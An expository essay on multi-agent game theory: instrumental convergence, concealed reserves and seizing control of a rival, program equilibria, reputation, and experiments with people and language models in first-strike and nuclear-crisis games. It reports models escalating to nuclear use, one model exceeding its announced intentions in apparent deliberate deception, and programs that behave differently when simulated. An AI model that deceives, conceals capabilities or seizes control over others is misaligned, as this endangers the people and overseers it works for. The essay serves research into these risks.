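POWER is harder to define when several agents choose at once, because what one agent can achieve depends on what the others do. Stavrianos, who worked on this problem under Turner's mentorship, notes that researchers intuitively expected advanced agents to fight over resources but had no clear way to formalise that intuition.

We could measure a player's power by the most it could earn against the other's actual strategy. In matching pennies, suppose A wins 1 if the coins match and B wins 1 if they don't. If both players toss fair coins, each has a power of one half, and their total power equals the 1 paid out each round. If both always play heads, A could win every round by continuing and B could do so by switching to tails, so each has a power of 1. When the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, their total power equals that amount only in a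 Nash equilibrium and is higher otherwise. Each player's extra power comes from the other's predictability, so an agent can reduce a rival's power by becoming harder to predict.

Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends ordering a pizza all want the same toppings, but each would give way if anyone suggested something else, then each has complete power over the order. He expects power to be at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not give way, but he leaves open exactly when seeking power means disempowering others.

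Computer experiments have explored this with two agents on a three-by-three grid, one representing a human and the other an AI. The human agent first learns a strategy while the AI agent moves at random. That strategy is then fixed, and the AI agent learns the best response to it. The experimenters compared the agents' POWER in all 81 combinations of positions.

When the human and AI agents always had the same rewards, their POWER was identical in every position. The human agent had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre of the grid and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914). When their rewards were independent, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5. Under one way of mixing the two cases, this conflict disappeared only once the correlation between their rewards reached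 about 0.2. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) extended the experiments to larger grids and to agents that can physically interact.

These results do not show that equally capable agents with unrelated goals would compete. Each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, so each cared where the other stood, but agents with unrelated goals need not care about this. The AI also knew the human's strategy exactly, while the human had learned its strategy before the AI had one. The experimenters used this unequal setup partly because two agents that respond to each other can have several equilibria, with different values of POWER. The experiments therefore leave out the case where two agents share a goal but cannot tell that they do, and each protects itself in case the other wants something else.

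### Reserves, concealment and control

An agent that fears provoking its rival might build a reserve in secret. Suppose an open reserve raises the chance of exploitation by 0.3, while a hidden one raises it by 0.6 if the rival finds it and has no effect otherwise. If the rival has a one in four chance of finding it, the average increase is 0.15, and a hidden reserve is worth building when p is above 0.29, compared with 0.38 for an open one. Secrecy has no advantage if the rival is at least 50 per cent likely to find the reserve.

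Secrecy has other drawbacks. A hidden reserve cannot deter, so the agent gets 60 instead of 90 when it is exploited by an opponent that would have left a visibly protected agent alone. Secrecy also makes the agent harder to model. Once a rival learns that agents can hide reserves, it has to allow for them even in agents that have none.

Taking control goes further than building a reserve, because it removes the other agent's ability to do harm. Suppose an attempt to take control gives the agent 90 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails. With a 95 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth 86. If p is above 0.175, that is better than both doing nothing and building a reserve that provokes no reaction. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth 74 and is better than both alternatives only if p is above 0.53. This fits Tarsney's view that instrumental convergence is most informative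 about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may not be very informative about agents with many strong rivals.

The agent's other values matter more here than they do for a reserve. If it counts taking away the other's freedom as a loss of 20, even an attempt with a 95 per cent chance of success is worth only 67, and p would have to be above 0.77. Thorstad's objection is strongest here.

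An agent that cannot predict its rival may want control, because a rival with fewer possible actions is easier to model. But to estimate its chance of taking control, the agent must predict how the rival will resist. Suppose p is 0.3, and the agent puts its chance of success at 95 per cent when it is really 80 per cent. It tries to take control expecting a payoff of 86 and gets 74 on average, when an unprovocative reserve would have given it 81.

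## How agents that cannot fully predict each other can still cooperate

An agent may be able to cooperate with a rival without fully modeling it. It may be enough that the agent knows the two reason alike, can run the rival's program, or sees some chance that the rival will reciprocate.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Kalai and Lehrer's players assume that their own choices reveal nothing about what the others will choose. Suppose instead that an agent in a single prisoner's dilemma thinks that, whichever move it makes, the other agent will make the same one with probability c. If it cooperates, it gets 3 when the other matches it and 0 otherwise, so it expects 3c. If it defects, it gets 1 when the other matches it and 5 otherwise, so it expects 5 − 4c. Cooperating is better when c is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At c = 0.9, the agent expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

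This way of choosing follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that an agent would most like to learn it had taken. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action only by its effects. The two theories differ most sharply in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, where an agent plays against an exact copy of itself and c is 1.

The same reasoning can prevent a first strike. In the vulnerable pair from the first-strike game, an agent that ignores similarity waits only if it thinks the probability that its rival will wait is at least 0.88. An agent that expects its rival to match its own choice with probability c expects a payoff of 30c − 20 from waiting and 8 − 13c from striking, so it waits if c is at least 0.65. In the resilient pair, it waits if c is at least 0.35.

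### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds a theory of learning on this idea. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment, which includes the other agents but not itself. In this theory, each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole *universe*, specifying both what the agent will do and what it will observe. The agent then updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations.

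Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in a universe where both players cooperate as in one where both defect. When it considers cooperating, it sets aside the second universe, where nobody cooperates, and predicts that the other player will cooperate too. This connection between the players' moves comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, and neither move causes the other.

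The theory measures how strongly an agent's beliefs connect its own strategy π with its environment ν by

S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))],

where w is the agent's prior. If S is zero for every pair, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. A positive S can speed up learning. Suppose each player's strategy has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, and the agent gives even odds that the other player is its copy. For a pair of copies, the limit on the agent's total forecasting error, counting forecasts of its own moves, is about 21 bits. It would be 40 bits if the agent treated the two strategies as unrelated. For two different strategies, the limit rises only from 40 bits to 41. These are upper limits, though, so the actual errors may differ less.

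Agents may also have reason to expect other agents to resemble them. The description of a universe with two copies of one program is about half as long as that of a universe with two different programs of similar length, so a prior that favours simple descriptions favours the copies. The paper proves that every *Solomonoff prior*, in which a program's weight halves with each extra bit of its shortest description, connects agents with their environments to some extent. It also gives practical reasons for similarity, such as that AI systems may share a base model, organisms may share genes, and separate agents may arrive at the same solution to a problem.

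### How two copies find each other out

In one of the paper's examples, such agents learn to cooperate. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the agent it exploits gets 0. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being its copy and 1 − α to the other's strategy being drawn independently from the same prior as its own.

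With these payoffs, defecting gains 1 against an unrelated player and loses 1 against a copy. An agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be its copy. If α is below one half, both agents start by defecting. Each time they make the same move, they gain evidence that they are copies, because two unrelated strategies would often have made different moves.

This evidence eventually leads the agents to switch to permanent cooperation if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where m is the prior probability that a randomly drawn strategy would keep defecting forever against a defector. α has to be above about 9 per cent if m is 0.1, and above about 33 per cent if m is 0.5. The threshold is higher in the second case because defecting together is weaker evidence that the agents are copies. Below the threshold, the two agents defect forever, even though they are identical.

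### A grain of truth about oneself

For its forecasts to converge, such an agent needs a grain of truth about a universe that contains itself and other agents that reason the same way. The paper provides this in two ways. The first extends the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult it. The second introduces the *Reflective Universal Inductor*.

The inductor is a single predictor that averages over all the universes that a certain class of programs can generate, and these programs may query the inductor. Each query specifies a history, a possible next bit b and a probability p, and the answer is whether the inductor gives b a probability above p. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random if the inductor's probability is exactly p. A program must fix the number of queries it will make for each output bit before making any of them.

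An agent that gets its forecasts from the inductor can look them up instead of simulating itself, so a program in the class can carry out the agent's reasoning. A universe containing several such agents is therefore among those the inductor averages over with positive weight. This gives each agent a grain of truth about the others and itself.

Programs that run forever without producing output add nothing to the inductor's forecasts, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them arbitrary behaviour. However, agents using the inductor must all share one prior, and the limit on queries means they can only plan approximately, over a limited number of steps. The convergence results still hold if the agents plan further ahead and more precisely over time. With a reflective oracle, agents can have different priors and plan without a limit.

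Both versions still require every agent to consult the same oracle, which the paper calls a form of "precomputed consistency". According to the paper, any practical approximation would probably lose the grain of truth, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain.

### Embedded equilibria

If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents converge in repeated games to approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*. These are like Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibria, except that each agent's beliefs also cover what its own moves reveal about the others. Two agents that each believe "I cooperate if and only if the other does" can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Both see the cooperation they expected, and neither finds out what would have happened if it had defected.

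In an *embedded equilibrium*, all the agents know a rule that specifies what the others would do if one agent made a move that it never makes in equilibrium. This rule replaces each agent's private beliefs about what the others would do. In a Nash equilibrium, the others would carry on as before. But if a designer requires all the agents to share the same parameters, changing one agent changes them all, and mutual cooperation becomes an embedded equilibrium. If agents start with the same beliefs about the universe, their behavior converges to something close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

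The theory leaves it to a designer or a natural process to supply the rule. Players cannot check the rule by watching the game, because it concerns moves that nobody makes. The subjective version, in which agents must learn their rewards as well as each other's strategies, is even more permissive. For any deterministic strategies, some beliefs make those strategies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The theory therefore shows that cooperation can be rational for such agents, but does not predict that they will cooperate.

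Predicting oneself can also strengthen the fears that a dogmatic prior creates. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence may believe that a new action would cause a disaster, and also that taking it would be a sign that the agent lives in a bad universe.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist can accept that the other player will probably make the same move and still defect. The agent's move does not affect the other player's, and defecting gives the agent a better outcome whichever move the other player makes. The philosopher David Lewis defended this conclusion in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). On this view, an agent should not cooperate merely because its cooperation would be evidence that the other player will cooperate too.

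*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replies that causal reasoning treats a choice as an intervention from outside the system, which is appropriate when the agent is separate from what it models. An agent whose deliberation is part of the universe it models will predict less accurately if it ignores what its choice reveals.

But the causal theorist can accept this information too. Both sides can agree that c is 0.9 and still disagree about whether a correlation that the agent does not cause is a reason to act, so more accurate prediction won't settle the dispute. Evidential reasoners can note that two of them playing as twins get 3 each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. Causal reasoners can answer that either evidential twin would have got 5 by defecting while the other cooperated.

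An agent can also come to cooperate through a false causal belief. In another of the paper's examples, an ordinary Bayesian agent gives some weight to an environment that copies its moves. It comes to cooperate because it thinks its own cooperation makes the other player cooperate, although the other player is a separate agent choosing at the same time.

### Overestimating similarity

An agent that overestimates c can lose heavily. If it believes c is 0.9 when it is actually 0.6, it cooperates expecting 2.7 but gets 1.8 on average. Defecting would have been better even by the evidential reasoner's own standard, with an expected payoff of 2.6. If the other player always defects, the agent gets nothing by cooperating.

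Counting how often two players have made the same move can easily lead to this mistake. Suppose 90 per cent of the players in a population cooperate, each choosing independently. Any two of them will make the same move 82 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold of 71 per cent. But a player has a 90 per cent chance of meeting a cooperator whichever move it makes. It expects 4.6 from defecting and 2.7 from cooperating, so even an evidential reasoner should defect. The decision depends on how much the other player's likely move changes with one's own, and a record of matching moves may be poor evidence of that.

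A rival can also produce a record of matching moves on purpose. Tit-for-tat matches a steady cooperator in every round without reasoning like one, and so does a player waiting for one especially valuable chance to defect. Even true copies may choose differently if one has information the other lacks, or if they are in different positions. In Nachbar's version of Chicken, two players do best by making different choices, so being exact copies puts them at a disadvantage.

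### Programs that read each other

An agent doesn't have to guess how similar another agent is to itself if it can inspect that agent's decision procedure. In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's source code before choosing a move. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) defines a *program equilibrium* as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

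The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one player submits it, it defects, and the other player gets at most 1. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to 1984.

The program avoids endless simulation because it only compares two texts. But it defects against any program that differs by even one character, including one that would behave identically. To cooperate, separately designed agents would have to agree in advance on the exact code.

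### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues, gives a more flexible solution. A program called FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

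It is not obvious what two FairBots will do, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. The answer comes from *Löb's theorem* in mathematical logic, which states that if a suitable formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates.
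2. Each would therefore cooperate, which would make P true.
3. The system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P itself. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The two programs can have different source code if each can prove what it needs to about the other. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could get a payoff of 5 by defecting. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues design a second program, PrudentBot, that defects against unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

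These programs search for proofs without a time limit. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length, so programs with bounded resources can cooperate in the same way if the limits are large enough.

### Cooperation by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that can cooperate without proving anything about its opponent. With a small probability ε, it simply cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

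When two of these programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each level has a chance ε of stopping, so the chain ends with probability one. At ε = 0.05, the chain averages 20 levels and exceeds 100 only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The program at the last level cooperates, and each program above copies the one below it, so the two players always cooperate.

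The programs that simulated each other to a fixed depth in matching pennies failed because each treated the other as one level shallower than it really was. Stopping the simulation at random avoids this, since every program in the chain is identical to the one the player submitted. The method also depends on both players being better off when they copy cooperation. In matching pennies, copying the opponent would help only the player who wants the coins to match.

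An opponent does not gain by trying to exploit the program if ε is small. At ε = 0.05, the program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time with an opponent that always defects, so that opponent averages 1.2 instead of the 3 it could get by cooperating. With the standard payoffs, both agents using the program is an equilibrium for any ε up to one third. Above that, an opponent could gain by defecting some of the time.

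With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, so the chain branches. At ε = 0.05, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 others, and the process has about a 95 per cent chance of never ending. The players could fix this by using a shared source of random numbers to make all programs at the same depth stop together.

Programs with different designs can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program that simulates its opponent and a FairBot that searches for proofs form a cooperative equilibrium. Two players can therefore cooperate without first agreeing on a method, which they could not do with the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

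Even full transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing only its own program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) lists the equilibria for one chosen library of programs. Depending on the equilibrium, the players both cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. Players that can read each other's code may still need some way to settle on a good equilibrium.

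### When nobody can verify the code

Program equilibria require each player to run the code it displays. If a player can display a cooperative program and secretly run one that defects, it gets a payoff of 5 against a trusting opponent. The displayed code then no longer binds the player, so the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma again.

Even imperfect inspection can help. Suppose it exposes a false display with probability d, and the other player defects whenever that happens. A player who cheats then expects 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d, compared with 3 from honest cooperation. Cheating has no advantage once d reaches one half.

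In the first-strike game, a false display mainly threatens the agent that believes it. Suppose a rival displays a program that waits, but will strike if that is not the program it is running. To wait, the agent must be as sure that the display is genuine as it would have to be, without a display, that the rival will wait. The agents with the most to lose from a surprise attack therefore need the most reliable inspection, and they may also be the least willing to let a rival inspect them.

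Even genuine code can mislead a player that simulates it, because a program that can distinguish a simulation from the real game can cooperate when simulated and defect when the payoffs are real. A player that relies on simulation therefore has to give its simulated opponent the same inputs that the real one receives.

### A small chance of reciprocity

Agents that know neither each other's code nor how alike they are may still cooperate if they will meet many times. Suppose two players will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, and each wants the highest total payoff. Both defect in the last round because no later round can be affected. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The players therefore never cooperate if each is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other shares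 this certainty, and so on.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) shows that a small doubt about the other player can lead players to cooperate. In one of its models, B thinks there is a probability q that A always plays tit-for-tat, and that otherwise A maximises its own payoff.

To see the effect, we first assume, pessimistically, that an ordinary A would always defect. B could cooperate until A defects, and defect in the last round regardless.

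| B's plan | Total against tit-for-tat | Total against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until A defects, and defect in round 100 | 302 | 99 |
| Always defect | 104 | 100 |

B risks losing 1 point for the chance to gain 198, so it should cooperate if q is above 1/199, or about half a per cent. In a game of only ten rounds, q would have to be above about 5 per cent.

But an ordinary A would not defect immediately against this plan, because it would get only 104. It could get 300 by imitating tit-for-tat for 98 rounds and defecting in the last two. If A imitates tit-for-tat, B has even more reason to cooperate in the early rounds. B also learns little from A's cooperation, since both an ordinary player and a tit-for-tat player would cooperate.

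Near the end, imitation is worth less and the players begin to defect. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and on q but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate in nearly every round. The result applies to every *sequential equilibrium*, a type of Nash equilibrium in which players also choose optimally after unexpected moves.

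### When the true type is missing from the prior

The model of Kreps and colleagues has no grain-of-truth failure, because B's prior includes both the ordinary A and the tit-for-tat player, and in equilibrium B knows how each would play. Without this knowledge, whether cooperation survives depends on which types B's prior leaves out.

Suppose B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that A plays tit-for-tat and a 95 per cent chance that A always defects. In fact A is an ordinary player that knows B's plan and imitates tit-for-tat, a strategy B hasn't considered. B cooperates in the first round because 5 per cent is well above the threshold for cooperating. A cooperates too, so B rules out constant defection and becomes certain that A plays tit-for-tat. They cooperate for 98 rounds. Then A defects in round 99, which B thought impossible.

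B still gets 295 points, far more than the 104 it would have got by defecting from the start. Its false certainty prolongs cooperation, because a better-informed B would have worried about the end of the game. But the same certainty would be dangerous if A's last move could do lasting harm. If that move disabled B and cost B 200 points, B would end up with 94 and would have done better never to cooperate.

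If B's list contains only players that never react to its moves, B defects from the first round, however cooperative it thinks A is, like the fixed-rate agent that faced tit-for-tat. B's list still omits the ordinary A, but now it also omits every player that returns cooperation.

Cooperation depends on A's beliefs as well as B's, because A must see some point in imitating tit-for-tat. Suppose A thinks that B will either follow the cooperative plan or always defect. In the game of 100 rounds, A should imitate tit-for-tat if it gives the cooperative plan a probability above 1/197, again about half a per cent. If A is sure that B would never believe A might be a tit-for-tat player, A defects at once and B never sees any cooperation to respond to.

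Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that, in a long game, a small chance that a player is of some other unusual type can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself, if the type is chosen suitably. Such doubt can also encourage aggression. In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, studied a monopolist that faces a series of possible competitors. If competitors think the monopolist might enjoy price wars, even one that does not may fight the first few to keep the others out. Uncertainty about a rival therefore helps cooperation only if the players take seriously the possibility that the rival rewards cooperation.

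### What each route requires

The three routes ask an agent to know quite different things about the other.

| Route | What the agent must know | What it can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | How the other's likely move changes with its own | The other's code, and how it would act in other situations |
| Transparency | Which program the other will really run | The other's goals, and how its program works if the agent can simulate it |
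| Reputation | That the other may return cooperation, and that many rounds remain | The other's true type |

Reputation requires the least knowledge. Over 100 rounds, a 0.5% probability that the other player is a reciprocator can be enough to support cooperation. But reputation needs repeated interaction, which a rival that can win outright with its first move may prevent. Similarity and transparency can both work in a single encounter. Similarity requires the agent to accept evidential reasoning, while transparency also works for causal reasoners, because a player's choice of program affects how the other program responds.

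Of transparency, similarity and reputation, only transparency can support cooperation without a hypothesis class that includes the other agent. A program that simulates its opponent needs no prior over opponents, because it runs the opponent's actual code. An agent that relies on similarity must estimate how strongly its choices correlate with the other agent's, and it may never be able to test that estimate. An agent that relies on reputation must already include reciprocating agents among its hypotheses.

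Partial knowledge of one kind can also make up for a lack of another. For example, an inspection too limited to predict a rival's actions might still reveal that both agents have the same design, which would give an evidential reasoner grounds for a higher c. Cooperation is hardest when agents of different designs meet only once, cannot inspect each other, and could each disable the other. None of the three routes helps much in that case, and whether the agents strike depends mainly on how much they would lose by waiting.

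## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Psychologists have tested how people behave, with money at stake, when two strangers meet only once and either can disable the other.

### People who can strike first

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) tested whether the mere possibility of an attack leads people to attack first. According to a follow-up study, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), each player had 1,500 yen and about a minute to press a button. The first to press paid 100 yen, made the other player lose 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

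Almost half of the players pressed the button. In a second condition, only one player in each pair had a working button, and only 1 of 26 pressed it. This suggests that most attackers in the first condition acted out of fear, since someone who only wanted to end up ahead of the other player could have pressed in either condition.

In the second condition, the opponent had no working button, which removed both the danger and the uncertainty about what the opponent would do. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of danger.

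The attackers' fear was fairly accurate, although Simunovic says in *The Preemptive Strike Game* that they had no good reason to expect that the other player would want to attack. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, each gets 950 yen on average. By the formula for the first-strike game, waiting is then better only if the other player is at least 82 per cent likely to wait. If half of the players wait, pressing is worth 1,175 yen on average and waiting 1,000.

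Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) note in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that the game has one equilibrium in which both players wait and another in which both press. The table compares their version, played by two individuals, with the other two versions.

| Study | Yen if both wait | Yen for striking first | Yen if struck | Lowest chance of the other waiting at which waiting is best | Share who struck |
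|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 82% | Almost half |
| Mifune and colleagues | 500 | 400 | 100 | 60% | About 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 67% | 19% |

In the 2016 version, attacking and waiting were worth about the same, given how people behaved. In the 2017 version, which had 176 players, waiting was worth 903 yen on average and attacking 861. The players who attacked either overestimated the danger or were willing to accept a lower average payoff for protection. The payoffs alone don't explain the attack rates, because players in 2016 needed less confidence to wait than those in 2017 but attacked about twice as often. The studies also differed in procedures and participants.

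Mifune and colleagues also had groups of three play the game after five minutes of discussion. They expected more attacks on groups, because people tend to see groups as more aggressive. Instead, groups facing a single person attacked most often, at about twice the rate in the other pairings. The groups may have attacked because they wrongly expected a frightened individual to strike. But a group also had more to lose, 1,200 yen in total against the individual's 400, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

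### Repeated play and hidden weapons

In the first-strike game in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players earn money over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses all earnings so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike back. The attacker gains no money. Abbink and de Haan found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and found that mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that fear led as many as 80 per cent of players to strike.

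A player who fears spite is worried about a kind of opponent that turned out to be very rare. This differs from a grain-of-truth failure, because the player may have considered that the opponent was peaceful but given that possibility too little weight.

In the 2019 experiment, players could buy one weapon for one Australian dollar in each of twelve rounds. Striking cost AU$1.50 and succeeded only if the attacker had more weapons. If both players had the same number, a strike deactivated both, and if the attacker had fewer, it deactivated only the attacker. Since weapons and strikes earned nothing, players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would have bought no weapons and never struck.

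In 29 pairs, the players could see each other's weapons, and in another 29 they could not. Strikes occurred in 13 of the open pairs but only 3 of the hidden ones, and one of those 3 was a mistake. Hiding the weapons did not reduce spending on them, which averaged AU$7.22 per player in the open pairs and AU$7.60 in the hidden ones.

Uncertainty about a rival's weapons prevented strikes in this experiment, mainly because a player who struck without seeing them risked deactivating itself. In 16 of the pairs with hidden weapons, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and nobody struck. In the pairs with visible weapons, one player got ahead in 17, and a player struck in 13 of those, 9 times immediately. The experiment varied what players knew about each other's strength, not how well they understood each other's strategies.

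The spending figures support the idea of a defensive reserve. Of the players who bought weapons in these two treatments, 82 per cent said they did so for protection, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to deactivate the other player. Apparently, people who say they want only safety keep arming even when a rival can't see their weapons and so can't be deterred by the exact number.

Unequal pairs fought more often than equal ones. When one player started half a weapon ahead, strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs, and in 15 of those the players were still only half a weapon apart. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half weapons. This fits the theoretical result that a large imbalance can be safer than a small one. When unequal pairs could also earn money by bargaining, strikes occurred in only 7 of 26 pairs.

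People also start wars when they have no reason to fear an attack. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the commitment problem that a shift in power creates, using a bargaining game in which only the declining side can start a war. There were fewer wars when the rising side could commit to a later division, but the drop was smaller than theory predicts. Messages between the players and repeated play with the same partner also reduced the number of wars. Attacks in an experiment are therefore not enough to show that doubt about the other side caused them.

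### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one between two copies of each model. Both sides chose actions at the same time from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before choosing, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next action. It then announced an intention, which it did not have to follow.

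Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. Nuclear posturing starts at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. In games without a deadline, the average forecasting error was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate the aggression it faced.

The models made some of their worst forecasts in games with deadlines. One turn before the end of a game, Claude was close to total victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to rely on conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose a wide nuclear campaign. The simulation, which occasionally replaces a choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents, then turned the campaign into all-out war.

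Payne also counts a third game as a failed forecast, but the accident explains most of that error. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, but the simulation again turned that choice into all-out war.

In these examples, the bad forecasts made the losing side overconfident rather than too quick to strike. GPT-5.2's aggression seems to have depended more on the prospect of defeat than on doubt about its rival. Its highest action in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines.

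Once nuclear weapons were involved, Claude often went further than it had announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor judgement or poor control, whereas Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy. This misreading resembles a missing hypothesis, but the forecasts do not show whether GPT-5.2 had ruled out deliberate deception or merely thought it unlikely. Payne measured how well the models predicted each other but varied only the opponents, scenarios and deadlines, so the experiment does not show how better predictions would have changed the games.

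The games between copies of the same model don't show whether similarity leads to restraint. In one, a copy of Claude escalated to a strategic nuclear threat by the sixth turn. But each model played only one such game, and the two copies led countries with different strengths.

### What imitation can show

Payne cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about nuclear strategy. Gemini referred to the "rationality of irrationality", an idea from that literature. A model that argues for striking first may be weighing the payoffs, or may be reproducing how people usually write about such a crisis.

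In either case, the experiment shows how the model behaves in that role, which matters if governments use similar models as advisers. The result may not hold for every agent that cannot predict its rival, because a model trained on different writing might choose differently with the same information and payoffs.

The models' explanations are also weak evidence of why they acted. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) cite research showing that a model's written reasoning often does not match its final decision.

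Running the game without the nuclear story would help separate strategic reasoning from imitation. The instructions in the 2017 experiment with people avoided words such as "attack", "defense" and "opponent". Experimenters could similarly give language models the same choices and payoffs under neutral labels. If the models no longer escalated, the story was probably responsible for the escalation.

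There is already some evidence that the story is not the whole explanation. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Earlier Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even when this hurt them. Payne sees strong parallels with how the newer models behaved in the nuclear games. But the models' training data also includes a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so consistent behaviour in both games could be partly imitation.

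### Models that think they face themselves

Long and Teplica tested whether language models cooperate more when told they are playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each point a model contributed therefore lowered its own payoff by 0.2 points and raised its partner's by 0.8.

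Some models were told that their partner was "another AI agent", and others that it was the same model as themselves. In the first two studies, the partners were in fact different models: GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The models were also instructed to favour the common good or their own payoff, or were given neither instruction. They played 100 games under each combination of instructions.

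The table shows how much the average contribution changed, in points per round, when the models were told they were playing themselves. The second study used reworded instructions, did not repeat the rules every round and left out the request for reasoning.

| Model | Common good, first study | Common good, second study | Own payoff, first study | Own payoff, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
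| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

(One sentence in the paper says that models with selfish instructions contributed less when they thought they were playing themselves, but its table of averages shows the opposite.)

Evidential reasoning could explain why the selfish models gave more in the first study. A selfish model that reasons this way should contribute if it expects each extra point it gives to be accompanied by more than a quarter of an extra point from its partner. But evidential reasoning cannot explain why models that favoured the common good gave less, since contributing everything is best for the group whoever the partner is. The much smaller effects in the second study also suggest that the wording mattered more than any stable reasoning about copies.

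Part of the effect might also come from naming any partner, because the models read a specific model's name in only one condition. Claude sometimes treated the repeated name as a hint that the game was competitive. Long and Teplica varied what the models believed about their partners, but gave them no better way to predict what those partners would do.

Weak signs of similarity may not affect people's willingness to strike either. In the 2017 experiment, the researchers sorted students into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The students attacked members of their own group and of the other group at the same rate, 19.3 per cent.

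### Models that read each other's programs

Language models can get more reliable information about a partner by reading its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models played program games by writing programs that analyse the opponent's code and adapt to it. Language models can therefore put some of the ideas behind program equilibrium into practice.

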